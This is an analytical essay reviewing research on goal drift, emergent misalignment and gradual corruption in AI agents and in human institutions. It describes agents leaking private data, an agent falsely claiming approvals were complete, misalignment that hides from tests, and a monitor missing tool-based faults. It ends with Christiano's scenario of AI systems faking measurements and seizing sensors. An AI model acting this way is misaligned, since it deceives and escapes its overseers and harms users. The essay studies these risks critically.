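Menon and colleagues also had the models manage a queue in a simulated emergency room. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while administrators sent messages pressing it to treat the sickest first. Critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients the agent put in the wrong order, divided by the maximum possible number of such pairs.

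Most of the newer models kept to their instructions over 45 steps, though less steadily than in the fund task. They also inherited much less drift. When they took over from GPT-4o mini in the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B still clearly drifted.

This is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Menon and colleagues ran each hospital test only five times, compared with ten for the fund, and each agent again had to choose between just two goals. The models may have recovered better because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments with several tools, or because they had stronger preferences about hospitals than about shares.

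The hospital test also illustrates why goal drift need not be corruption. To get a perfect score, an agent has to put an insured patient with a sprained ankle ahead of a dying patient without insurance, and most people would prefer that it drift from that goal.

### Coding agents and the values they already have

A model may drift towards the values it learned in training when its instructions conflict with them. Saebo and colleagues tested this with coding agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Each agent had to complete 12 tasks in a row while following a rule that favoured one value over another. The rules set useful data against privacy, convenience against security, or speed against security. The researchers tested each pair in both directions, with and without code comments that argued against the rule, and ran each of three models ten times on every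 version.

In one version, the rule required the agent to make payments faster by relying on an earlier login check instead of checking again, while the comments contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. It showed no comparable drift when the rule required the extra check and the comments contained arguments for speed.

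GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted when a rule required them to write passwords into the code or to pass on personal data without anonymizing it. They almost never drifted in the opposite direction. Haiku rarely broke any rule unless it had read comments arguing against that rule.

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 behaved differently. When the rule required it to protect privacy and the comments complained that anonymous data made predictions less accurate, it sometimes passed on names, email addresses and phone numbers. It openly mentioned in its replies that it was doing this. Privacy was apparently a weaker value for this model, or it gave more weight to the complaints.

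Arike and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry, since their agents moved more readily from profit to low emissions than the reverse. They couldn't tell whether the models preferred low emissions or the messages in that version were more persuasive. Saebo and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they found the asymmetry in several pairs of values. But all their pairs concern privacy or security. The comments also accumulated, so an agent on its ninth task had read many more arguments than one on its first, and time itself may have contributed little to the increase.

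A change in values probably doesn't explain the drift towards security. The agents moved towards something they seem to have valued all along, and a human programmer might also stop writing passwords into code after enough objections. This is reassuring if the model's original values are good, because it may return to them when someone gives it a harmful instruction. But a model with bad values might abandon good instructions in the same way, and its overseers would then mistake a gradual loss of restraint for a corruption of its values.

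### Tests on models released in 2026

Arike and colleagues warned that their simulation was already too simple to measure drift reliably in the best models. Experiments on newer models have examined other changes that can occur during a long task.

For *ContextEcho* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 long sessions in which people had worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied the context at various points and, in the copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a fresh conversation, a model might say it had no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. Another model rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer matched the usual style of an AI assistant. The researchers then compared these ratings with those for answers given after meaningless text of the same length.

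Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points on this scale, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 0.16, and GPT-6 lost 0.01, a change indistinguishable from zero. In the larger study of all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Text from an unrelated session had much the same effect, and a reminder of about 78 tokens reversed most of the drift. A long session moved the model no further than a short one, which doesn't fit the claim that small changes add up.

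The size of the effect is uncertain because five judging models gave conflicting ratings of whether the average answer had become more or less like an assistant's. The questions also tested the model's manner rather than its goals, and an agent that starts to express enthusiasm for Python may still do the job it was given.

Researchers can also look for this sort of change in a model's internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that this activity stayed close to its usual pattern in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. It isn't yet clear how such patterns relate to behaviour. When Ding and colleagues pushed one model's internal activity back towards the assistant pattern, its answers didn't become more like an assistant's.

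An agent can lose an instruction when its context becomes too long, because the program may replace the older parts with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) studied how this affects rules in seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, a company had forbidden emails to outsiders, and someone later asked the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer.

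No model broke a rule while the full text was in its context. After the program summarised the context, the models broke the rules 30 per cent of the time. Chen also checked the summaries and found that the models never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 38 per cent of those it left out. They broke company rules far more often than basic safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, which models often follow without a reminder. The violations evidently came from missing text rather than a change in the models' values, since the models obeyed every rule that was still in their context.

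Very long tasks can also end in a more general breakdown. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to how full the context was. An agent that can no longer run its business has departed from its goal, but it has not necessarily acquired another one.

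### What the wording of an instruction can do

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, provides an unusually direct comparison of clear and unclear instructions. An AI agent at an invented Hong Kong investment firm had to email clients about their returns, and a manager complained six times that it was reaching too few people. In one version, the system prompt specified who was eligible, namely existing professional clients who had consented to marketing. The agent contacted someone else in 4 of 15 runs. In the other version, the prompt just described the agent as helping with client communications and reports, and it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. (Voroshilov's summary gives 2 of 15 for the clear prompt, but that figure comes from a test with only three complaints.)

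The model, clients and complaints were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the prompt. An agent with a vague job and an impatient manager may conclude that it should write to more people, without caring any less about consent. Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on such problems, and nearly all the runs used one model, but the difference is large.

The experiment also supports part of the claim about gradual corruption. Each email was well written and contained the right figures, so a reviewer reading them individually would have found nothing wrong. The problem became visible only when someone compared the list of recipients with the list of eligible people.

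### Whether the agents' values have changed

None of these experiments establishes that an agent's values changed. In each, the agent may instead have copied a pattern, misunderstood or lost an instruction, followed values it already had, or failed to do what it was trying to do. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that testers also lack an agreed way to distinguish drift from sensible adaptation. For example, a military agent that changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence may be doing its job well.

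A fresh context also removes the effect. If the agent is the model itself, its values seem not to have changed, because these experiments didn't alter the weights. But if the agent is the model together with its context, a long record could give it a new aim, much as ten years in an unusual job can change a person. Even if erasing those ten years would restore the person's old self, it would be odd to insist that they hadn't really changed. On this view, starting a fresh context replaces the agent rather than correcting it.

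Even on this broader view, experimenters would need to show that an agent had acquired an aim rather than a habit. They could test a fund manager that kept pursuing profit after it should have switched to low emissions in several ways:

- They could restate the original goal clearly, check that the agent understood it, and see whether it still pursued profit.
- They could give it a new way to make money that had never appeared in its context. An agent that wanted profit would use it, while one that was copying its earlier purchases would have nothing to copy.
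- They could tell it that profit no longer did anything to reduce emissions. An agent that had mistakenly thought it was still serving its original goal should then stop.
- They could announce that they were about to restore the original goal, and see whether it gave anything up to prevent this.

An agent that kept pursuing profit in all these tests would have something very much like a new value. The evidence for this would be even stronger if the agent's memory or retraining carried the aim into later tasks.

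A better experiment would also start with something the model cares about without being told to. Arike and colleagues studied only goals that they had set in a prompt, and they recommend that others examine goals that come from training. *Model vs. User* (2026) comes closer, as it measures which of two competing values a model expresses at the beginning and end of a conversation. The balance often shifted even when the researchers hadn't steered the model towards either value. However, this doesn't necessarily mean that the model's underlying values changed, since people also express different values depending on whom they are talking to, usually without a change in what they value.

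An agent can do great harm without any change in its values. If a summary of the epidemic planner's context left out the rule about consulting the public, the planner might release its vaccine even though it cared about consent as much as before. Its overseers could prevent this by always keeping the rule in the context. This would do much less to restrain a planner that no longer cared about the rule.

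## What has been measured across updates and among groups of agents

Giving an agent a fresh context removes the drift that built up during a long task, unless something carries the change forward. That could be notes or instructions the agent left for itself, further training that changes its weights, or other agents copying what it did. The epidemic planner's habits would need at least one of these routes to last fifteen years.

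### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some agents keep notes on what worked and consult them in later tasks. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lesson that helps with one task can cause harm in another. The agent was a personal assistant to a fictional woman, Alice Chen, with access to 89 files that included her emails, appointments and bank records. Depending on the test, it could change its standing instructions, how it handled its memory, or its tools and reusable procedures. The weights of the underlying models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna) stayed fixed.

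Das and colleagues built 48 sequences and ran them with each model. In each sequence, the agent first did five tasks in which it could update itself, then took five safety tests in which it couldn't. During the first five, it learned whether it had completed each task and could try again if it hadn't, but it never received feedback about safety. An agent that couldn't update itself took the same tests for comparison.

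In one sequence, Grok 4.3 gave itself a permanent instruction to include full membership numbers in all work on insurance and benefits. Alice later wanted to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and her request also asked for the membership numbers and banking details. The agent's message included her insurance numbers, bank account number and balance. One could argue that the agent only did as it was told, but the agent without the update handled the same request safely. In another sequence, Kimi K2.5 instructed itself to assume the usual authority whenever something needed approval. It later drafted an email to a supplier's coordinator in which it claimed that all internal approvals were complete.

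Das and colleagues used an automated search to choose their safety tests. It rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that an agent that had updated itself would fail and one that had not would pass. The updated agents failed 316 of the 720 final tests. The others failed none, but that zero comes from how the tests were chosen. The method is a reasonable way to find out whether such failures exist, but a poor way to estimate how common they are.

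A fairer comparison includes every version the search tried. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the others failed 833 (24 per cent). Only the updated agent failed on 514 versions, and only the other agent failed on 242. Even this difference may be inflated, because the search favoured versions on which the two agents' results would differ.

The updates also made the agents more useful. In the final tests, agents that could update themselves completed 47 per cent of the tasks, compared with 36 per cent for those that couldn't. A user who looked only at how much work got done would want to keep the updates, much as the epidemic planner's overseers welcomed faster decisions.

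An instruction to assume authority would probably alarm a careful reviewer who read the updates, but the experiment didn't include a reviewer. A fault in a tool is easier to miss. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the agent remembered to ask, rather than by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only about 55 per cent of the harmful outputs that involved tools, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in the tool.

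An assistant that puts a bank balance in a message about dinner may still care about privacy as much as before but be following a rule it wrote for a different purpose. In that case, deleting the rule might fix the problem. But a written rule can influence behavior much as a value does if nobody deletes it and each new version of the agent inherits the file containing it. Das and colleagues tested their agents only after all five updating tasks, so their results don't show whether the failures built up from one update to the next.

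### Learning from rewards

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, make the stronger claim that an initially aligned agent will converge on unaligned behaviour when its experience rewards it for departing from its training.

In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained to write computer code when it solved maths problems. One version was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and another with rewards for correct answers and for using code. Each agent then solved up to five easy problems, kept a record of the points it had earned, and tried a hard problem. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent lost 0.7 points for writing code and 0.2 for reasoning without it.

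| Model | Used code on hard problems, at first | After five easy problems | Solved hard problems, at first | After five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| Trained on pairs of answers | 59% | 29% | 62% | 49% |
| Trained with rewards | 57% | 17% | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 47% | 32% | 25% |

The agents learned from easy problems that code was hardly ever worth using, which was true of those problems. Using code carried an extra penalty of 0.5 points, so it was worthwhile on an easy problem only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points. It hardly ever did, because Han and colleagues had deliberately picked easy problems that Qwen3-4B could reliably solve. On a hard problem, an improvement of 10 percentage points was enough.

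The agents then applied the lesson where it didn't hold. For the version trained with rewards, the share of hard problems on which it used code was 40 percentage points lower, which raised its average score by 0.2 points per problem. But the share it solved was also 14 percentage points lower, which reduced the score by 0.7. Han and colleagues describe this kind of drift as self-interested, but the agent ended up scoring half a point per problem lower by the standard it had been given. It seems to have misjudged when code was useful, and it is odd to call using code a value.

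The results don't look much like tipping either. As the number of easy problems rose from none to five, this version's use of code fell from 57 per cent to 41, 32, 27, 22 and 17, with the largest fall at the first step. This gradual decline fits the third premise of the gradual argument better than a sudden flip would, although it covers only five steps. The change was entirely in the text that the agent carried forward, so erasing that text would undo it.

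### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training is harder to undo, because it changes how a model responds in every later conversation. Developers often *fine-tune* a model, training it a little more on examples of a particular task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code and reported that fine-tuning could have an effect far outside the task, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity.

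The users in the training examples hadn't asked for insecure code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that users wanted for teaching, so the flaws alone can't explain it. Perhaps the model learned to be the sort of assistant that would put a flaw in someone's program without telling them, and that would give bad advice about other things too.

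Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even odd aesthetic preferences. They disagree about the cause. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned from human writing, some emphasise the intention that the examples imply, and others attribute the effect to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody can yet choose between these explanations, because the evidence for each comes from a different mix of models, data and training methods.

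Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a model could learn to give bad advice on one subject without behaving worse in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. Among versions that had learned the advice equally well, they found no meaningful difference in how the models behaved elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model had learned its narrow training examples, the worse it behaved in general. They cite work by Soligo and colleagues suggesting that this happens because behaving badly in general is easier to learn than behaving badly on only one subject.

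Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The answers readers had voted down made the models misaligned, and the answers readers had liked most did too, though to a lesser degree. This matters for the gradual argument because a developer might well approve popular answers as training data. However, Domingues and colleagues found almost no misalignment in models they had fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts as their bad ones. The two teams used different data and scoring, so it isn't clear how often harmless examples do damage.

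Scoring misalignment is a problem throughout this research. Researchers usually ask a fine-tuned model a few dozen questions or fewer and have another model rate the answers. The results depend on the questions, the rating model and the cutoff between good and bad answers. A model that has merely become less competent can also look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall score could have quite different faults, so an overseer who tracked only that score might miss a change from one fault to another.

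### Sudden change and easy repair

Emergent misalignment would support the gradual argument more if it developed slowly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether it does in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the phases in the opposite order. At regular intervals during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and counted the misaligned answers.

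Misalignment rose sharply as soon as the risky training began. The repair seemed even faster, since about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of the misalignment. The repaired model then stayed well behaved when the risky training resumed, but largely because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the repaired model could become misaligned again.

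Turner and colleagues had earlier reported a sharp transition inside the model at the point where it became misaligned. Rao and colleagues looked for a similar transition by tracking the direction in which training was changing the weights. The direction turned suddenly once, at around step 200, but the turn didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later phases.

The sharp rise in misaligned answers may be partly an effect of the scoring. Rao and colleagues counted a coherent answer as misaligned if the judging model gave it less than 30 out of 100. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the average then falls to 20 in steps of 10, the share of answers below 30 rises from 0.1 per cent to 2, 16, 50 and 84 per cent. The share barely changes at first and then rises sharply, even though the average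 score falls at a constant rate.

The argument about gradual corruption depends on how much a model changes between inspections. A developer who tests a model before and after fine-tuning will see a large change even if it happened smoothly during training, and harmful outputs such as advice to electrocute oneself are easy to notice. Emergent misalignment is therefore a poor example of corruption that passes every inspection.

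It would be a better example if the tests were bad, as they might be if a developer fine-tuned a model to write code and tested only its code. Domingues and colleagues also cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some attempts to remove the misalignment only hid it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained certain cues. If developers kept only the models that passed, they could be selecting for hidden faults, as Clymer and colleagues fear.

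The experiments don't show whether mild damage accumulates. In most of them, the researchers deliberately chose bad examples and trained on them until the effect was large. Nobody in these studies gave a model a long series of slightly flawed updates with a normal safety test after each. Rao and colleagues came closest with their three-phase experiment, and found that good training could still reverse the effects of bad training. A developer who kept retraining on sound data might therefore limit this sort of drift, as even a weak correction does in the simple models of drift.

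### Copying what the others do

A single agent's bad habit matters more if other agents pick it up. Han and colleagues tested whether this happens with eight copies of Qwen3-8B, each of which had $1 million and had to decide whether to invest it in a shared pool. In one version, if at least four agents invested, everybody's money grew by 20 per cent. If fewer did, the investors lost 20 per cent and the rest kept what they had. After each of three rounds, each agent saw what the others had chosen and earned.

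Han and colleagues, who call investing "collusion", trained some of the agents not to collude. In this version, 77 per cent of the untrained agents colluded, compared with 57 per cent after training on pairs of answers and 36 per cent after training with rewards. The rates then rose again as the agents saw colluders benefit. In one run, five of the eight trained agents invested in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

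Little about this behavior seems sinister. The agents were instructed to make as much money as possible, and investing together made everybody richer, including those who didn't invest. Through experience, they learned to take an action that they had been trained to avoid but that best served their instructions. Most of the result therefore follows from the reward scheme. In a fairer test of alignment, the rewarded action would harm someone, and the agents would be told that avoiding this harm mattered more than the reward.

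The experiment is more informative about how copying spreads. When collusion needed six or all eight agents, early attempts failed and the rate fell, often almost to zero by the last round. A deviation can spread through a group of agents or die out, depending on what happens to the first few who try it.

In another test, eight agents, some acting as bar owners and some as residents, bargained for six rounds over issues such as a night-time noise limit. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent proposed no change, or one that didn't favour its own side. By this definition, a resident who accepted the existing limit to keep the peace would also have committed a violation. Violations became more common among untrained Qwen3-4B agents and GPT-4.1-mini agents, but stayed rare among the trained ones. Training can evidently hold up under social pressure, at least for a few rounds.

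### What happened on Moltbook

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected examples of agents behaving badly on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages and reply to each other. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others said they had joined and began to write its scriptures. In a discussion about destroying human civilisation, some agents added details to the plan and called the exercise academic or hypothetical. Another agent proposed replacing English with a compact symbolic language, and others suggested improvements.

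These are anecdotes. Wang and colleagues don't report how many posts they read, how many were harmless, or how the same models behave alone. An agent that writes scripture for a lobster religion may be playing along with a joke. Some examples also include sensible behaviour. When one agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others warned against using it and recommended replacing it. Wang and colleagues still classed the exchange as a collusion attack because the replies joined in the joking tone.

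They also make a theoretical claim, that a society of agents can't keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe. In their model, the agents produce text, and each agent then learns from a sample of what they all produced. A probability distribution π\* represents how often an ideally safe system would give each possible response. The state of all the agents after *t* rounds is Θₜ. If nothing from outside enters, then

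I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ)

where *I* measures how much information the agents' state contains about the safety standard. A photocopy of a photocopy can't contain more detail of the original than the first copy did, and the same is true here. But the two sides may be equal. Agents that reproduced themselves perfectly would stay exactly as safe as they were, so the formula alone doesn't prove that safety decays.

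Wang and colleagues start from the fact that a sample can miss rare responses. If a response has probability *p*, the probability that a sample of *N* responses will not contain it is (1 − p)ᴺ. A response with a probability of 1 per cent will therefore be missing from about 37 per cent of samples of 100. Wang and colleagues assume that when a sample contains neither a response nor anything similar to it, the agents become less likely to produce that response in the next round. On that assumption, rare but important safe behaviour should fade away.

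This argument leaves out the samples that contain the response too often. If agents match the proportions in their sample, the response disappears in 37 per cent of cases, but its share averages about 1.6 per cent in the rest, so the overall average is still 1 per cent. Rare responses do die out eventually, because a response that has disappeared can't return. But this applies equally to rare harmful responses, and in a society that starts out safe, the harmful ones are presumably rare. Something else has to favour harm, such as the competitive pressures that might give drift a direction.

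Emergent misalignment also casts doubt on the assumption about missing responses. If training on code can change a model's views on violence, then training on one kind of good behaviour might help preserve another kind that is missing from the sample. The assumption could still hold if these behaviours count as similar, but then a sample would rarely miss everything similar. The measure of danger is also doubtful, because a society that answered every question with the same polite refusal would be very far from π\*, the ideal system, which gives many different safe answers, but would not threaten anyone.

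### Whether any correction gets in

Moltbook is not a test of the theorem, which applies only if no information about human standards reaches the agents after the start. Wang and colleagues describe Moltbook as a closed system when they discuss the examples, but their summary calls it open-ended and contrasts it with two closed systems they built. They also give no evidence that the agents on Moltbook retrain on each other's posts, which their theoretical model requires. A company would break the isolation just by replacing the model behind an agent with a newer one that people have tested and corrected.

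Wang and colleagues built two systems that come much closer. Both used Qwen3-8B and ran for 20 rounds. In one, an agent wrote questions for another to solve, and both learned from the results through reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed a topic and saved summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers tried to trick the agents into answering 50 harmful requests and tested how truthfully the agents answered 817 questions.

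The agents that learned through reinforcement became easier to trick and less truthful. The average harmfulness of their answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they were already quite easy to trick at the start. The agents with a shared memory lost their resistance to being tricked more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster, possibly because they repeated each other's mistakes.

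This is the longest series of updates in any of these experiments, and the decline continued through most of it. But Wang and colleagues didn't run a comparison group that learned for 20 rounds with some outside correction, so it's unclear whether isolation caused the decline or any further training would have. Researchers have known since 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Also, a model that refuses less and makes more false statements has not necessarily acquired new aims.

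Most of the remedies Wang and colleagues suggest would add outside correction. People or fixed rules could filter what the agents learn from, fresh real-world data could enter the loop, and overseers could regularly compare the agents with the original version and restore it if the agents had moved too far from it. Wang and colleagues didn't test any of these.

### The missing reviewer

In tests, changes in conduct can persist beyond a single task, and training on a narrow subject can alter behaviour far outside it. But the argument about gradual corruption concerns changes that somebody inspects and accepts, and none of these experiments included a human reviewer. Das and colleagues could fairly easily add one, who would see each update and be able to reject it, and continue for several hundred tasks instead of five. A second group of reviewers could compare each version with the original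 as well as with the previous one.

If the agents still became steadily more dangerous, this would be much better evidence for the gradual corruption argument than anything measured so far. If the reviewers stopped nearly all the harmful updates, the argument would have to rely on subtler changes, more capable agents, or reviewers whose own standards had slipped.

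## When the people and institutions that set the goals change

A reviewer whose own standards have slipped may approve a harmful change in an AI system, or even ask for one. Suppose the epidemic planner's values never drift. It wants only to carry out the health ministers' instructions, and it does so perfectly for fifteen years. In the first year, the ministers tell it to save lives and consult the public. During a bad winter, they take emergency powers and find that these make governing much easier. In the sixth year, they tell the planner to treat public meetings as a source of infection, which is accurate. In the tenth, they ask it which meetings are likely to cause political trouble.

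An auditor who compared the planner's conduct with its instructions would find a perfect match every year. But in the first year, the ministers would have been appalled by the instructions they gave in the tenth. By their own earlier values, the ministers have become corrupt, and the planner has faithfully done what they now want.

### Taking power for good reasons

The ministers may have meant well throughout. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) suggests that humans may have evolved to seek power for the good of the group and then use it for themselves.

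Someone who wants to overthrow a bad ruler needs supporters, and few people can lie convincingly for long. A rebel who honestly believes that he will rule for everyone's benefit should therefore attract more supporters than one who secretly plans to enrich himself. Once he has power, other inherited tendencies lead him to enjoy it, want to keep it, and come to believe that his family deserves a larger share of the food. Ancestors who behaved like this left more descendants, so the pattern spread without any of them planning it.

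If this is right, a person's belief that they are acting for the common good is poor evidence that they are. Suppose half of all would-be rulers would rule well. If 90 per cent of that half feel sure of their good intentions, and 80 per cent of the other half feel just as sure, then knowing that someone feels sure raises the probability that they would rule well only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

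Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The rule holds even when the benefit seems clear, because the person assessing the benefit would be using the same faulty judgement that made the rule necessary. Yudkowsky still thinks results ultimately matter most, and he expects humans to get better results by following the rule than by considering each case separately.

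Yudkowsky doesn't think a well-designed AI would need this rule. He regards the tendency to be corrupted by power as a specific biological adaptation that would not appear spontaneously in an AI. That is reasonable for a machine whose designers write its motives from scratch, but language models learn from human writing and might pick up the tendency there. A machine could also come to value power for its own sake through intrinsification, which doesn't require an evolutionary history. And even if Yudkowsky is right about AI, the planner would still take its instructions from humans, who do have this tendency.

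His evolutionary explanation is plausible but hard to test, and the post contains no data. Many hunter-gatherer bands also seem to have had no chief with much power to abuse, so it is less clear how the tendency could have evolved.

Ajeya Cotra, in *Does power corrupt?*, suspects that it is more common for people who are already corrupt to gain power than for power to corrupt people. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. She thinks he was equally ruthless before he made his billions, while he had them and after he lost them. If power corrupts, good people should avoid it, but if it mostly attracts the corrupt, good people should try to get more of it.

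One of Cotra's readers replied that people don't know themselves well enough to follow this advice safely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they would use power badly. If people who would use it badly are four times as likely as others to get it, that chance rises to about 31 per cent once this person has succeeded. If they are nine times as likely, it rises to 50 per cent. So even someone whom power would never change has a reason to be wary of seeking it.

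The planner's instructions could get worse because individual ministers change. They could also get worse if every minister kept the same character but each round of promotions favoured slightly more ruthless people. Price's equation, applied to officeholders, separates these two effects.

Cotra accepts that power can also harm people who start out good. They may be misled by people who want favours, get used to a way of life that they would lose by resigning, or have to do harm to stay in power. Another reader describes the temptation to save one's influence for a more important occasion, and then to save it again when that occasion comes. A minister could spend a whole career without using it.

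### Experiments on sliding into dishonesty

Psychologists have tested on a small scale whether minor wrongdoing leads to worse. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) showed people pictures of jars partly filled with pennies and asked them to estimate how much money was inside. According to *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of brain research, participants had an incentive to guess too high or too low. Depending on the condition, a false estimate could benefit or harm them or their partner. When lying benefited the participants themselves, their lies grew larger as the experiment went on.

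Garrett and colleagues also scanned participants' brains. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, declined as people kept lying for their own benefit, and a decline from one trial to the next predicted a further increase in dishonesty on the following trial. The review suggests that the amygdala may encode some form of moral standard that weakens as the lying continues. A more modest interpretation is that lying felt less unpleasant with practice. Getting used to cutting people open doesn't show that a surgeon cares less about her patients.

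Other results don't fit a gradual slide. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which some participants could commit a severely corrupt act straight away, while others had first taken part in minor corruption. Those who got the opportunity abruptly were more likely to take it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, Nils Köbis said that people might be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly, especially when the decisions come in quick succession.

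These findings are compatible, because people's lies may grow with repetition even if severe corruption more often results from a single tempting offer. The argument about gradual corruption also doesn't require the slow route to be the usual one. Auditors look for events like large bribes, so the slow route might be less common overall and still account for much of the corruption they miss.

The evidence that dishonesty grows over time is not very strong, though. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), dishonesty seemed to decline slightly, whereas Garrett and colleagues had found an increase. This result was exploratory and came from a different task, so it isn't a failed replication. Pay may explain the difference. Garrett and colleagues paid for one randomly chosen trial, while the later experiment paid for every correct one, so its participants may have got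 used to the money as well as to the lying.

Dishonesty research as a whole also has problems. In *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, Bartoš examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles and concluded that probably only a small share would replicate and that many studies had gone unpublished. Of the 61 articles with several results, 11 contained a set that looked too good to be true. His analysis doesn't single out studies of gradual dishonesty, but it is a reason not to put much weight on any one of them.

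How people justify their past actions may matter too. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* reports that thinking up moral justifications for past misconduct led to more misconduct, particularly among people who saw being moral as less central to their identity. Two of its experiments used only imaginary situations. The finding fits Yudkowsky's warning, since a minister who has just justified last winter's emergency powers has an argument ready for using them again this winter. But none of these experiments followed anyone through ten years in office, and they measured behavior rather than values.

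### Steering by what can be measured

An institution can also go wrong while everyone in it keeps the same values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes Christiano's warning in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning would improve our ability to "get what we can measure". For instance, a city might judge its police by the number of reported burglaries. The police could reduce that number by preventing burglaries or by making them tedious to report. Officers who care about burglary will mostly try to prevent it, but a powerful AI system that optimizes only for the number will do whichever is easier.

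*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes how this might happen to a whole society. AI systems begin to run factories, choose investments and design drones. Their plans soon become too complicated for people to judge, so people judge the results instead. Investors see that their accounts are growing, and generals see that their cities survive the war games.

Some of these results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a fraudulent scheme that reports excellent returns. A factory colludes with its auditors and announces profits it never made. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because they can still earn a good score by corrupting the messages sent from the city.

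People fix each of these problems by penalising a system if anyone later discovers a fraud, auditing the auditors, and checking on the city by satellite. The fixes work, and life improves in every way people can measure. But each fix also teaches the systems to avoid anything that might eventually lead to a report of trouble. As the systems become more capable, the easiest way to do this may be to control the reports.

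By then, other AI systems have built most of the sensors and are responsible for checking them. People can train an AI watchdog to look for danger, but it will always report something frightening, and they can't tell its real warnings from its false ones. Eventually the systems seize or destroy the sensors and replace their data with reports that everything is going perfectly, and anyone who tries to interfere is stopped or dies.

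Patches can hide a problem while reducing it. Suppose a society has 990 faults that its sensors can detect and 10 that they can't, and each round of patches removes 90 per cent of the detectable ones. After three rounds, about one detectable fault remains, along with all 10 hidden ones. The society is much safer, because it has about 11 faults instead of 1,000. But its sensors now miss about 91 per cent of them, and it has less reason than ever to look for the rest. If more capable systems create new hidden faults, the danger will grow while the sensors continue to report almost none.

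Christiano doesn't present this story as his forecast. He made the alignment problem somewhat harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected. The strangest part of the transition takes about three years in the story, and he thought a longer transition would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. People can still shut everything down fairly late, but no country dares to do it alone because it would fall behind militarily.

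Nobody's values need to change in this scenario, although the slow decline makes it look like a corruption of values. From the beginning, the AI systems aim to make things look good, while people want to be safe and prosperous. The measurements were always a poor stand-in for what people wanted, and the difference matters more as the systems get better at exploiting it. The scenario is therefore closer to the standard picture, in which the machine has the wrong goal from the start.

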